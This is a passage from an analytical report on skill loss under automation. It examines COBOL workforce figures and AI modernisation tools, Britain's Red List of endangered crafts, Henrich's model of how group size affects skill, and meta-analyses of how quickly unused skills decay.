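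The US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count COBOL programmers separately from other computer programmers. Hypercubic instead assumes that the United States has 100,000 COBOL specialists and that 10,000 of them retire each year. It compares those retirements with the 5,500 openings a year that the Bureau projects for programmers in all languages, and treats the difference as a shortfall in recruits. But those openings come almost entirely from people leaving the occupation, so COBOL specialists alone could hardly account for 10,000 departures a year unless most of them have other job titles. It is more likely that Hypercubic's figure for the number of specialists or their retirement rate is too high.

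### A younger mainframe workforce

The most hopeful figures come from BMC, which sells mainframe software. BMC (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people who work with mainframes and found that 66% were millennials or members of Generation Z, up from 37% in 2018.

Much of that increase would have happened anyway. Millennials are usually defined as people born between 1981 and 1996, and Generation Z comes after them. Together they included everyone aged 37 or under in 2018 and everyone aged 44 or under in 2025. In a workforce with ages spread evenly from 25 to 65 and steady recruitment, their share would have risen from about 33% to 50% without any change in the age profile. That is a rise of 17.5 percentage points, compared with the 29 that BMC found.

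Fixed age bands avoid this problem. TechChannel's *Mainframers Are Getting Younger, and Other Takeaways From BMC's Annual Survey* reports that people aged 18 to 49 made up 53% of respondents in 2018 and about 80% in 2025. The share aged 50 or over therefore fell from 47% to about 20%, a drop that the passage of time alone can't explain.

A cohort calculation shows how big this change was. In 2018, BMC found that 47 of every 100 mainframe staff were 50 or over, 16 were between 38 and 49, and 37 were younger. If ages were spread evenly within each band and everyone retired at 65, about 25 of the oldest group would still be at work in 2025 and nine of the middle group would have turned 50, making 34 people aged 50 or over. The workforce would have to have grown from 100 to 170 for those 34 to be only 20% of it. If it stayed at 100, about 14 of the 34 must have left before 65, with people under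 50 filling every vacancy.

A wave of early departures is possible, especially during the pandemic, but BMC may also have reached different people. It recruited respondents by email and, according to TechChannel, they were its clients. A rival survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In Planet Mainframe's *2025 Mainframe User Survey* (2025), 70% of respondents had worked with mainframes for 20 years or more. A year later, Planet Mainframe's *Arcati 2026* (2026) reported that the largest groups had between six and 20 years' experience, and it attributed the change to who took part. The later survey had only 92 usable responses.

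The 2025 BMC and Planet Mainframe surveys can hardly both be right about the same workforce. If 66% of mainframe staff were under 45 and 70% had at least 20 years' experience, then at least 36% were in both groups. More than a third of all mainframe staff would have started by about age 24 and never left.

The bigger difficulty is that mainframe staff include system operators, database administrators, security specialists and managers as well as COBOL programmers. Anter and Schettenhelm report in *DevOps Insights From the 2025 BMC Mainframe Survey* that 60% of respondents named Java as their most-used mainframe language. A BMC director told TechChannel that firms use Java for the parts they often change and leave the core code in COBOL. A young Java programmer at such a firm would count towards BMC's 66% but would not be able to repair the core code.

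Shares don't show totals either. If a workforce of 1,000 shrinks to 500 while the share under 50 rises from 53% to 80%, the number of people under 50 falls from 530 to 400. BMC's figures are good evidence that young people are joining the mainframe workforce, and they count against the claim that everyone is about to retire, but they don't show how many people can maintain COBOL.

### The language and the business rules

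Learning COBOL is a fairly small part of replacing a COBOL programmer. IT World Canada reported that Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs, with 343 million lines of code, and "a few hundred" COBOL programmers. With 300 programmers, that would be more than a million lines each. David Brown, the manager responsible, said it was fairly easy to hire Java programmers and teach them COBOL, but he was more worried about losing the people who knew why the bank's programs worked as they did.

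Brown expected newcomers to need a year or more to learn this, and he wanted to hire them early enough to overlap with the people they would replace. He admitted that the extra cost was hard to justify to the bank, which had not yet had any problems. An age profile helps with a decision like this if it covers one bank's staff, or better still the staff who understand one system. The average age of COBOL programmers worldwide is irrelevant to a bank where only two people understand a system and both are 62.

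Waiting until experienced programmers have left can be expensive. David Garza, whose firm converts old software, described a client that had spent $1 million reconstructing the business rules in its programs after the people who knew them had gone. He said the work would have cost $200,000 and taken a tenth of the time if those people had still been there. Garza sells this service, so he is not a neutral source, but employers do struggle to fill COBOL jobs. In Saginaw County, Michigan, where COBOL programs run everything from payroll to the prosecutor's office, a COBOL programming job had been vacant for two years, and the county was paying retired employees to come back.

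Government COBOL systems are particularly exposed to retirements because the rules they implement keep changing. The US Department of Agriculture used COBOL programs to handle $25 billion in farm loans and other schemes, and the laws governing those schemes changed every year. Its technology chief said that updating the code had become harder as the people who wrote it left.

### AI tools that read and translate COBOL

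By spring 2025, engineers were using AI systems to explain old COBOL programs, write the missing documentation and translate the code into newer languages such as Java, according to Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help*. McKinsey, a consultancy with its own AI tool for this work, estimated that AI had cut the cost of modernising one large transaction system from more than $100 million to well under half that. The Social Security Administration expected its AI-assisted upgrade to take three years and cost about $1 billion, according to a person who knew of the plan.

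By 2026 AI agents could also operate mainframes, using software such as Hypercubic's to run jobs and read the results. Employers are more cautious. In BMC's *Trust Powers AI on the Mainframe* (2026), a survey of more than 1,300 mainframe staff and decision makers, 40% were willing to let AI recommend changes in how they manage code, and 23% to let it make them. These answers measure trust, which may lag behind what the tools can do. Insurance Journal said in 2025 that experienced engineers would have to supervise the work for the foreseeable future, but coding agents have since improved so much that this may no longer be true of the translation itself.

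Engineers can check a translated program by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results, and AI can help them write the tests. But when nobody has documented the old program, its behaviour is the only record of what it should do. Matching results then show that the new program does the same thing, but not whether an odd calculation is a legal requirement or a mistake from 1985.

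Whether AI replaces the lost skill or makes people more dependent on machines depends largely on how employers use it. Translating COBOL into Java can reduce dependence on a few specialists, since far more programmers know Java. Java programmers would still have to learn the business rules. If an employer never asks anyone to read the new code, it may end up with millions of lines that no person understands, though it would still have a much larger pool of people to recruit from.

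Using AI to maintain COBOL systems is more likely to increase dependence. A BMC manager told CIO Dive that AI models trained on old code were helping newer staff cope with the gaps left by retiring engineers. That solves the employer's immediate problem but encourages never-skilling, because it gives the employer less reason to pay for the year or more of learning that Brown had in mind. The employer would then rely on one machine to calculate the payments and another to repair the first. It could have more and younger programmers even as the number able to make a repair unaided fell to zero.

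The best time to use these tools is before the veterans leave. Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps records of €41 trillion in financial assets, has been testing AI that documents how its old programs work, because the engineers who know them are retiring. Engineers who are still there can correct the AI's mistakes and explain odd calculations. An employer can then check what younger staff have learnt by asking them to repair a planted fault without the AI.

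## Training capacity and minimum numbers: the case of craft trades

Recruits need somebody to learn from, so an occupation that has lost most of its members may recover slowly even when plenty of people want to join it. Craft trades are a good example. Factories long ago took over most of the work of making clogs, saws, sieves and pianos, and in some of these trades only a handful of people in Britain can still do the work by hand. A British charity has tracked these trades since 2017.

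### The Red List of Endangered Crafts

The charity Heritage Crafts (formerly the Heritage Crafts Association) modelled its Red List of Endangered Crafts on conservationists' lists of threatened species and rare farm breeds. The first edition, *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017), classed a craft as viable if it had "sufficient craftspeople to transmit the craft skills to the next generation". A craft whose makers can meet every order is still not viable by this definition if none of them can train a successor.

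The list covers crafts that depend on manual skill and knowledge of traditional materials, and that people have practised for at least two successive generations. It sorts them into four categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently viable | There are enough makers to pass on the skills |
| Endangered | There are enough makers for now, but their numbers or market may be shrinking, or most of them may be old |
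| Critically endangered | The craft is at serious risk of dying out, for example because it has few makers, little training or no means of passing on the skills |
| Extinct | Nobody in the UK practises the craft any more, and the last maker stopped within the past generation |

The first edition also had a "data deficient" category, which held eight crafts, including swordsmithing and corn dolly making.

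No category has a fixed headcount. Bertram thought the number of makers a craft needs would vary and that the number it has is often hard to establish. As a rough guide, a craft with fewer than five makers would probably be critically endangered and one with more than 100 would probably be viable. Between those figures, the charity uses its judgement. It starts from the numbers of skilled makers and trainees, which it calls objective criteria. It then considers how endangered the makers believe their craft to be, their average age, the training on offer, the state of the market and whether things are getting better or worse.

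No official register exists for most of these crafts, so the charity gets its numbers by contacting organisations and individuals. It produced the first edition on a grant of £7,650, contacting about 700 of them. For the 2025 edition it contacted more than 900, according to Practical Boat Owner's *The Red List*. The numbers are less reliable than a licence register's because nobody would reply for some crafts in 2017, and the people who did reply counted differently, some including part-timers and amateurs and others leaving them out.

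### Results from 2017 to 2025

The 2019 figures come from the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019), and the 2025 figures from Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* (2025). The IHBC, a professional body for building conservation, gives the 2023 figures for comparison in *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025).

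| Edition | Crafts assessed | Critically endangered | Endangered | Currently viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Over 165 | 17 | 45 | 93 |
| 2019 | 212 | 36 | 70 | 102 |
| 2023 | 259 | 62 | 84 | 112 |
| 2025 | 285 | 72 | 93 | 115 |

The number of critically endangered crafts more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2025, from 17 to 72, but most of the increase for which there is a breakdown came from the charity looking at more crafts. Between 2017 and 2019, the category gained 16 crafts that were new to the research and six from other categories, while three must have left it. Without the new entries, it would have grown from 17 to 20 instead of 36. Between 2023 and 2025, it gained nine new entries and three crafts from other categories, and lost two. Without the new entries, it would have grown from 62 to 63 instead of 72. New entries account for 25 of the net increase of 29 crafts over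 the two periods.

The list is better evidence of how many British crafts are in trouble than of how fast they are declining. Newly listed crafts may have been declining for decades before anyone asked about them. And where people work for 40 years, a craft that has stopped training can go from one edition to the next without losing any practitioners.

### Paper moulds and sieves

Between the first two editions, one craft died out and another was revived. Papermakers lift pulp from a vat on a mould, a frame covered in fine wire, with a loose wooden rim called a deckle around it. In 2017 Bertram classed papermaking by hand as viable but noted a shortage of mould makers. Ron MacDonald, the last person making the moulds, died that year with no trainee to take over, and the 2019 edition listed mould and deckle making as extinct. Sieve and riddle making was listed as extinct in 2017 and as revived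 in 2019.

MacDonald's death did not change the number of papermakers. Their craft could pass the charity's test while relying on one man in another trade for its most important tool. A planner who wants to know whether people could take back a function therefore has to count the suppliers of its tools and materials as well as the people who perform it. The same survey found makers worried about supplies of particular clays, timbers and canes, and about finding anyone to make keys for woodwind instruments.

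The result also depends on how finely the charity divides a craft. In 2017 it rated tanning as viable but tanning with oak bark as critically endangered, and shoemaking as viable but carving clog soles by hand as critically endangered. It rated coopers who made barrels for spirits as viable and those who made them for beer as endangered. Counts of all tanners, coopers and shoemakers would have shown no problem in any of the three trades. There is no natural place to stop dividing, and with fine enough divisions every trade would include a skill close to extinction. It is useful to count two skills separately when a customer or a planner couldn't accept one as a substitute for the other.

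### Why teachers limit regrowth

When the charity asked makers in 2017 what threatened their crafts, many talked about training. Apprenticeships and teaching within families had declined, and colleges had closed courses or shifted them from making towards design and theory. In 2025 the lack of structured training was still one of the main pressures on these crafts, along with rising costs and weak markets, according to the BBC's *Clog making and thatching*.

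How many new makers a craft can produce depends mainly on its teachers:

training throughput = (teachers × trainees per teacher × share who finish and stay) ÷ years of training

Bertram's evidence is what makers wrote or said and includes no figures for these terms, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a craft has 100 makers who each work for 40 years. It loses 2.5 makers a year on average and needs that many recruits to stay the same size. If ten of the makers teach, each takes one trainee at a time, training lasts four years, and half the trainees finish and stay, the craft gains 1.25 makers a year. It will eventually shrink to 50 makers, however many people apply. A craft of 20 makers who all teach on the same terms gains 2.5 a year, enough to sustain a craft of 100, so it has better prospects than the larger craft despite its lower headcount.

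Most makers have good reason not to teach, because they work for themselves and earn nothing while they explain something. In 2012, 78% of people working in heritage crafts in England were self-employed. Suppose a maker earns £30,000 a year from 1,500 hours of work, or £20 an hour. Spending 300 of those hours on a trainee costs £6,000 a year, or £24,000 over four years, before any wages or spoilt materials. The trainee's work may repay some of this later, but not if the trainee leaves early, and one who finishes may set up as a competitor. Makers told Bertram that this cost, and the lack of funding to cover it, stopped them taking on trainees. On these invented figures, £60,000 a year would compensate another ten makers and double the craft's throughput, which is cheap compared with trying to restart the craft later.

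Raising the number of trainees per teacher is hard. Makers run popular classes, but many last only a day or two, which is enough time to learn the basics or a single technique. Few attendees take the craft further. Some teachers have had very little training themselves, and beginners can't easily tell which ones because many crafts have no recognised standard. These courses can raise the practitioner count while the number of people who can do the most difficult work keeps falling.

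There is also a delay before a graduate can teach. Suppose training takes four years and a maker then needs ten years' experience to teach the whole craft. Somebody who starts today will be ready in 14 years. If the present teachers are all 58 and plan to stop at 70, they will all have left in 12 years. The craft would still have competent makers then, but some would have to teach before they were ready. Bertram's respondents described something similar already happening, with inexperienced teachers passing on a lower level of skill. Other teachers taught modern substitutes for the traditional methods because those were all they had learnt.

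A craft needs customers as well as teachers to recover. Some makers thought it unfair to encourage young people into a craft that would not support them. By contrast, if people had to take back a function from machines, the demand for their work would return at once, but teaching would compete with that work. If the insurance office with 100 of the 160 claims handlers it needed took ten of them off claims to train newcomers, the share of claims it could cover would fall from 62.5% to about 56% until the first newcomers qualified. Managers in that position would be tempted to put off the training, which would prolong the shortage.

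### Henrich's model of small groups

Skill in a very small craft might decline even if every maker who leaves is replaced. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) built a mathematical model of how this could happen.

In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Copying is difficult, so most of them end up less skilled than that person. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the best of these becomes the person whom the next generation copies. A large group makes more attempts and is more likely to produce somebody exceptional. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

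−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of people who learn from one another |
| α (alpha) | How far the most common result of copying falls short of the person copied, in whatever units measure the skill |
| β (beta) | How widely the results of copying vary |
| ln | The natural logarithm |
| 0.577 | Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve that Henrich chose |

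That curve is a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N people drawn from it is on average β ln N better than the mean. If everyone could copy the best person perfectly, average skill would therefore rise by β ln N. But copies fall short by α − 0.577β on average, and subtracting this from β ln N gives the formula.

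Average skill falls when the loss is larger than the gain, which happens when N is below

exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α is five times β, the threshold is exp(4.423), or about 83 people. If α is seven times β, it is exp(6.423), or about 616. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7. The next table shows the change per generation for an easier and a harder skill, with β set to one point on a skill scale.

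| People who learn from one another | Easier skill (α = 5) | Harder skill (α = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 200 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

A group that shrinks from 1,000 people to 200 keeps improving at the easier skill but starts to lose the harder one. Henrich expected people to settle on simpler methods that a group of their size could keep up, so the decline need not end in total ignorance.

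Henrich devised the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period, as the model would predict if they were easier to learn to make. From an estimated 4,000 inhabitants, Henrich excluded children, older adults and the sex that did not practise a given skill, which left about 800 people learning from one another.

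### Experiments on group size

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea on 366 male students, according to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores. They put the students in groups of two, four, eight or 16 to play a computer game for 15 rounds. At the start, each player saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In later rounds, players could look at another group member's design, knowing its score, and copy or improve it.

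By the last round, nobody was still drawing the net in eight of the 15 pairs, five of the 12 groups of four, two of the 12 groups of eight and one of the 12 groups of 16. The researchers concluded that larger groups were better at keeping and improving skills. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded instead that players in larger groups performed worse.

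In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex and three co-workers estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of ending up with only the arrowhead. If players acted independently, both members of a pair would do so 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but all 16 members of a large group would do so only about 3% of the time. These percentages fit the results well. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw the net, but the difference was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one person who keeps a difficult skill. This is a more modest claim than Henrich's, which concerns the average, but one such person might be enough to teach the others.

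Other experiments have had mixed results. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found an advantage for larger groups in a study of 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to make paper planes in chains of eight generations. Each student studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation before making their own. When students studied one plane, the average flight grew by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the last. With two planes it grew by 0.22 metres and with four it shrank by 0.23 metres, but neither change was reliable.

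Students who saw four planes had a better plane available to copy, but they copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. They also had to look at all four, whereas Derex's players could pick a good design and ignore the rest. Having many masters seems to help only if learners can tell which ones are good and spend their time with those. British crafts that lack recognised standards may therefore benefit less from their number of masters than the model implies.

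### The dispute over the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticised the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They objected first to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, because in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learnt only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, group size made no consistent difference to skill.

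Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), replied that the original paper had already accounted for learning from parents. If people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent, skill changes more slowly, but the threshold does not change. It disappears only if everyone learns solely from their parents. Studies of foragers suggest that people learn first at home and later from others, such as a famous hunter. Henrich and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, but the dispute matters little for modern occupations, where few people learn only from a parent.

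The Tasmanian evidence is weaker. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one involved breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If so, they gave up an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. Henrich had described the same canoes as crude rafts that women towed by swimming alongside. In their reply, he and his colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little depended on this one example.

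Comparisons between living or recently recorded societies don't settle the matter either. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside some other explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. Henrich and colleagues answered that several of the negative studies had used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours. The model counts everyone who shares knowledge, so a band of 200 that trades with ten others belongs to a much larger population. This is a fair criticism of those studies, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic would have to measure contact between peoples who may have left no record of it. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself found support for the theory. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing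 Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reported that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding societies.

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution in Henrich's model with an ordinary bell curve. Small groups still lost difficult skills, but a fall in numbers did less damage. If β is one, cutting a group from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the expected skill of the best performer by 2.3 points under the Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.9 under a bell curve with the same overall spread. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and nobody knows which one describes real craftspeople better.

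Vaesen and colleagues also objected that the model treats people's skill as fixed once they have learnt it. A shrinking group might make up for losing its best members if the rest practised more. Specialisation also gives people more practice. If a village of 100 people leaves all its metalwork to two blacksmiths, the work will probably improve because they do it all day, even though the model would predict a collapse because only two people are now learning metalwork from each other.

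### What the model means for a profession with written records

Planners can't use Henrich's formula to set a minimum headcount for a modern profession, because nobody has measured α and β for one. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate them for different tools. Applied to headcounts from the Red List's rough guide, the formula implies that a craft of 100 people can maintain any skill for which α is less than about 5.2 times β, while for a craft of five the limit is about 2.2 times. Without measurements, we can't tell whether thatching or bell founding falls within those limits, let alone air traffic control. Bertram noted that some crafts, such as making armour, have had a very small market for a long time, and in 2017 armour making counted as viable.

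Learning at a distance also changes what N means. The Red List counts makers in the UK, but a British maker may learn from videos, books or a colleague in Japan, so the pool could be much larger than the national headcount. In a profession that automation has largely taken over, the pool could be much smaller than the headcount. If 100,000 people hold a licence but only 300 still do the work by hand, the exceptional performer on whom the model depends must be one of those 300. The other 99,700 would be using the machine and learning little from one another about working without it.

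Written records should reduce α, since a learner with a manual makes fewer mistakes than one who can only watch. In the harder case above, lowering α from seven to six would cut the threshold from 616 people to about 227. Records also preserve the best past methods. In Henrich's model, a poor generation leaves its successors with nobody better to copy, so losses build up. If every generation could learn from a complete account of the best work ever done, each would fall short of it by about the same amount, and the decline would stop.

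Written instructions never contain everything a person needs to do a task. Those for a tax calculation come close enough that the method can survive on paper almost intact, but instructions for carving a clog sole leave out how hard to press and what the wood feels like when the knife is about to slip. Bertram described craft knowledge as largely tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words, and thought it would survive only through continued practice. A craft with a full library may therefore be nearly as likely to lose its skills as one without. Video helps with some of this knowledge, but a learner still needs somebody to point out mistakes.

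Losses in the model are also slower than losses from retirement. With 50 makers and the easier of the two skills, the average falls by half a point in a generation. If a generation lasts 30 years and people work for 40, three-quarters of those makers will have retired by then, and the craft will have needed about 37 successful trainees to stay at 50. A profession with only 50 practitioners left should therefore first find out how many of them are teaching and how many more years those teachers will work.

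## How fast unused skills fade

People who have stopped doing a job can help take it back only if they still have enough skill. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how quickly skills fade, mostly by teaching beginners a task and testing them again days or months later.

### Measuring the loss

In the standard experiment, researchers train people, test them, keep them away from the task for a while, then test them again. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divide the fall in the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If trainees average 80 points at the end of a course and 72 points six months later, and the standard deviation at the end of the course was 10, they have lost 0.8 standard deviations.

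The second test can hide some of the loss, because people start to relearn a task as soon as they try it again. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses the first of ten putts by more than two feet and then lands the other nine within six inches of the hole. On average, the golfer would seem to have lost very little skill. A poor first attempt may not matter in golf, but a patient whose heart has stopped needs the first chest compressions to work. Tatel therefore used people's first attempt after the break wherever a study reported it. Many studies gave only an overall score, so the estimates of decay are probably too low.

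The first test, given right after training, can also overstate how much a trainee has learnt. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) distinguish between how easily a person can produce a response at a given moment and how firmly the person has learnt it. A trainee who has just repeated a movement fifty times may do it very well that afternoon and noticeably worse the next morning. Researchers using the standard experiment count the difference as skill decay, although the trainee had never securely learnt the movement to the higher level.

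People can also trade speed for accuracy. Tatel collected 1,352 comparisons of performance before and after a break, and in 378 of them people did better after the break. Most of these breaks lasted a week or less, so the second test probably just served as more training. But 122 of the improvements followed longer breaks, and in 16 of those the same people had become faster but less accurate, or the reverse. A researcher who recorded only the measure that improved would have missed the decline in the other. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reported a broader measurement problem among 150 people who learnt air traffic control simulations and search tasks and came back a month later. Different ways of measuring and analysing their performance gave biased estimates of how much skill they had lost, especially when they were relearning during the test.

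People tend to underestimate how much they have forgotten, so testing them is more reliable than asking them. *When AI Takes Over* (Dinerstein, 2025) describes experiments in which online participants learnt to translate Latin, predict the output of computer code or trace a line with the mouse controls reversed, then returned after one to three weeks. On average, they had expected only 47% of their actual decline in Latin, 41% in coding and 72% in tracing. A survey that asked retired practitioners whether they could still do the job would probably overestimate how many could.

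### Average losses

Tatel and Ackerman's meta-analysis *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives the best estimate of how fast skills fade. It pools 1,344 results from 457 earlier reports, all on skills that involve movement, such as suturing or putting a golf ball, so it leaves out purely mental work. Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, reports how large the original gains in skill were and projects when they would disappear.

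| How researchers scored the task | Average gain from training, in standard deviations | Loss per month, in standard deviations | Half the gain gone after | All of it gone after (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.08 | 6.5 months | Just over 15 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.06 | 13 months | About 27 months |
| A mixture of both | 2.47 | 0.06 | 11 months | About 30 months |

The line that Tatel fitted to the accuracy results starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations at the beginning of the break. Adding 6.5 months of losses at 0.08 per month gives a total of 0.77, about half of the 1.49 gain. The monthly losses alone would add up to only 0.52 in that time.

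A loss of one standard deviation can greatly reduce the number of proficient practitioners. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course, their scores follow a bell curve, and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average. About 840 of them pass. On Tatel's line, accuracy falls by one standard deviation in roughly ten months without practice. If everyone's score fell by that much, only 500 would pass, although all 1,000 would still have their course certificates.

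These averages are a poor guide to any particular task. The length of the break accounted for only about 14% of the differences between studies in accuracy and 5% in speed. Long breaks were also rare in Tatel's main dataset, where 44% of the 493 intervals were shorter than a week and only 14 intervals were longer than a year.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the source of the earlier standard estimate, pooled 189 results from 53 articles. It reported almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, but the losses did not rise steadily. In Tatel's table of its results, people lost an average of 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days and 1.03 after six months to a year. These two figures are probably close because the studies with short breaks used tasks that people forget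 quickly, such as memorising nonsense syllables, rather than because skills stop fading after the first week.

Tatel tested this explanation by applying the 1998 method only to studies of movement skills from the same period. The average loss of accuracy in the first week fell to 0.13 standard deviations. After more than a year it was 2.51, though based on just seven results. Movement skills seem to last well for a week or two before the losses become serious.

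Tatel also looked for signs that journals' choices about what to publish had distorted the averages. Losses of accuracy were somewhat larger in theses and technical reports than in published work (0.53 standard deviations against 0.35), although chance could explain the gap. Tatel suggests a possible reason for it, which is that people who study training would rather publish evidence that it lasts. But the losses grew 0.09 standard deviations a month more slowly in the unpublished work. Tatel thought publication bias was unlikely to have changed the results much. Still, the difference in monthly rates is as big as the average monthly loss of accuracy, so that average is less certain than it looks when given to two decimal places.

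### Three curves with the same half-life

Anyone who hears that a skill has a half-life of 6.5 months may assume that people lose half of what remains in every further 6.5 months, as happens with a radioactive element. That would be exponential decay. People might instead lose the same amount every month, which would give a straight line, or lose a lot at first and then less and less, as in a power law. The following formulas all leave half the gain after 6.5 months, where *t* is the number of months without practice:

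exponential: 0.5^(t/6.5)

straight line: 1 − t/13, until it reaches zero

power law: (1 + t)^−0.344

The table shows how much of the gain each would leave. The last column is Tatel's fitted line for accuracy, with its early drop.

| Months without practice | Exponential | Straight line | Power law | Tatel's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% | 62% | 68% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
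| 13 | 25% | 0% | 40% | 15% |
| 24 | 8% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

For the first six months, the curves are close enough that ordinary variation between studies could easily hide the differences. After two half-lives, the exponential leaves a quarter of the gain, the straight line leaves nothing and the power law leaves 40%. After five years, lapsed practitioners would still have about a quarter of what they had learnt under the power law, but almost nothing under the other two. The power law's figure also depends on the unit of time, and would be 37% if the formula counted days instead of months.

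Tatel concluded that skills decline in a straight line. Curves fitted the speed results and the mixed results no better than a line did. They fitted the accuracy results better, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people would eventually start to improve again without practice.

The straight line also has problems. It predicts an accuracy loss of 0.25 standard deviations, or 17% of the gain, before any time has passed. If that loss is real, people must lose skill faster in the first few days than they do later, as they would on a curve. After two years, the line predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations, which is more than the 1.49 that training added and would leave people worse at the task than before they first tried it. The real decline almost certainly flattens out before then, so the line is best treated as a rough summary of the first year.

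The other difficulty is that the meta-analysis mostly compares different people doing different tasks. If the studies with long breaks happened to use tasks that are easy to forget, the decline would look steeper than it is for any one task. To find the shape of the curve, researchers would have to train a large group on one task, divide the group at random, and test each subgroup once after a different interval. Few have done this over intervals of years.

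A measured half-life is therefore useful by itself, but multiplying it is not a reliable way to predict what happens later. The longest break Tatel used in fitting the lines was 24 months. Tatel left out two studies with breaks of five and ten years because they were so far from the rest. The fitted lines give a usable average up to about a year, but no useful information about how much people still know after more than two years.

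### What slows the loss

According to Arthur and colleagues, earlier reviewers regarded overlearning, which means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, as the most important influence on retention. In one experiment, soldiers who had overlearnt how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun later forgot less of it. A 1992 meta-analysis also found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found little evidence of one, largely because 87% of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to work out the amount of overlearning. Tatel checked whether the number of training trials or the size of the original gain affected the rate of decay and found no notable effect. Overlearning plausibly slows forgetting, and some direct evidence supports this, but nobody can yet say how many extra hours of practice would double a skill's half-life.

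Tatel found that accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations a month faster in laboratory tasks than in real-world ones. The average decline across all tasks was only 0.08 a month, so the half-life of 6.5 months is probably too short for most real work that involves movement. Medical, sporting and military tasks did not differ clearly from one another.

Mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 analysis, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. Some of the cognitive tasks were as artificial as the nonsense syllables, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Still, it gives some reason to think that an out-of-practice claims handler or programmer would lose more skill than an out-of-practice carpenter. The newer meta-analysis can't be used to check this because it leaves out such work.

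Studies seem at first to disagree about whether complex skills fade faster. Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better, particularly those with many separate steps. Yet in surgical training, beginners tend to lose the harder skills first. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies. In one of them, medical students trained in keyhole surgery for two days and returned 11 weeks later. They could still grasp and clip objects as well as before, but had got worse at tying knots.

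One possible explanation is that people usually spend longer learning a complex job and care more about it, whereas students on a two-day course spend too little time on the hardest parts to learn them properly. Tatel's complex tasks were also mostly real-world ones, so the apparent benefit of complexity may come from doing something that matters. A planner can't assume that people will remember how to do a job just because it is complicated.

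Most jobs include both continuous tasks, such as steering, and fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, so this distinction doesn't help much in predicting which occupations will lose their skills first. Researchers have long believed that people retain continuous tasks better, but Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, and Tatel found a clear advantage for continuous tasks only when the score mixed speed and accuracy.

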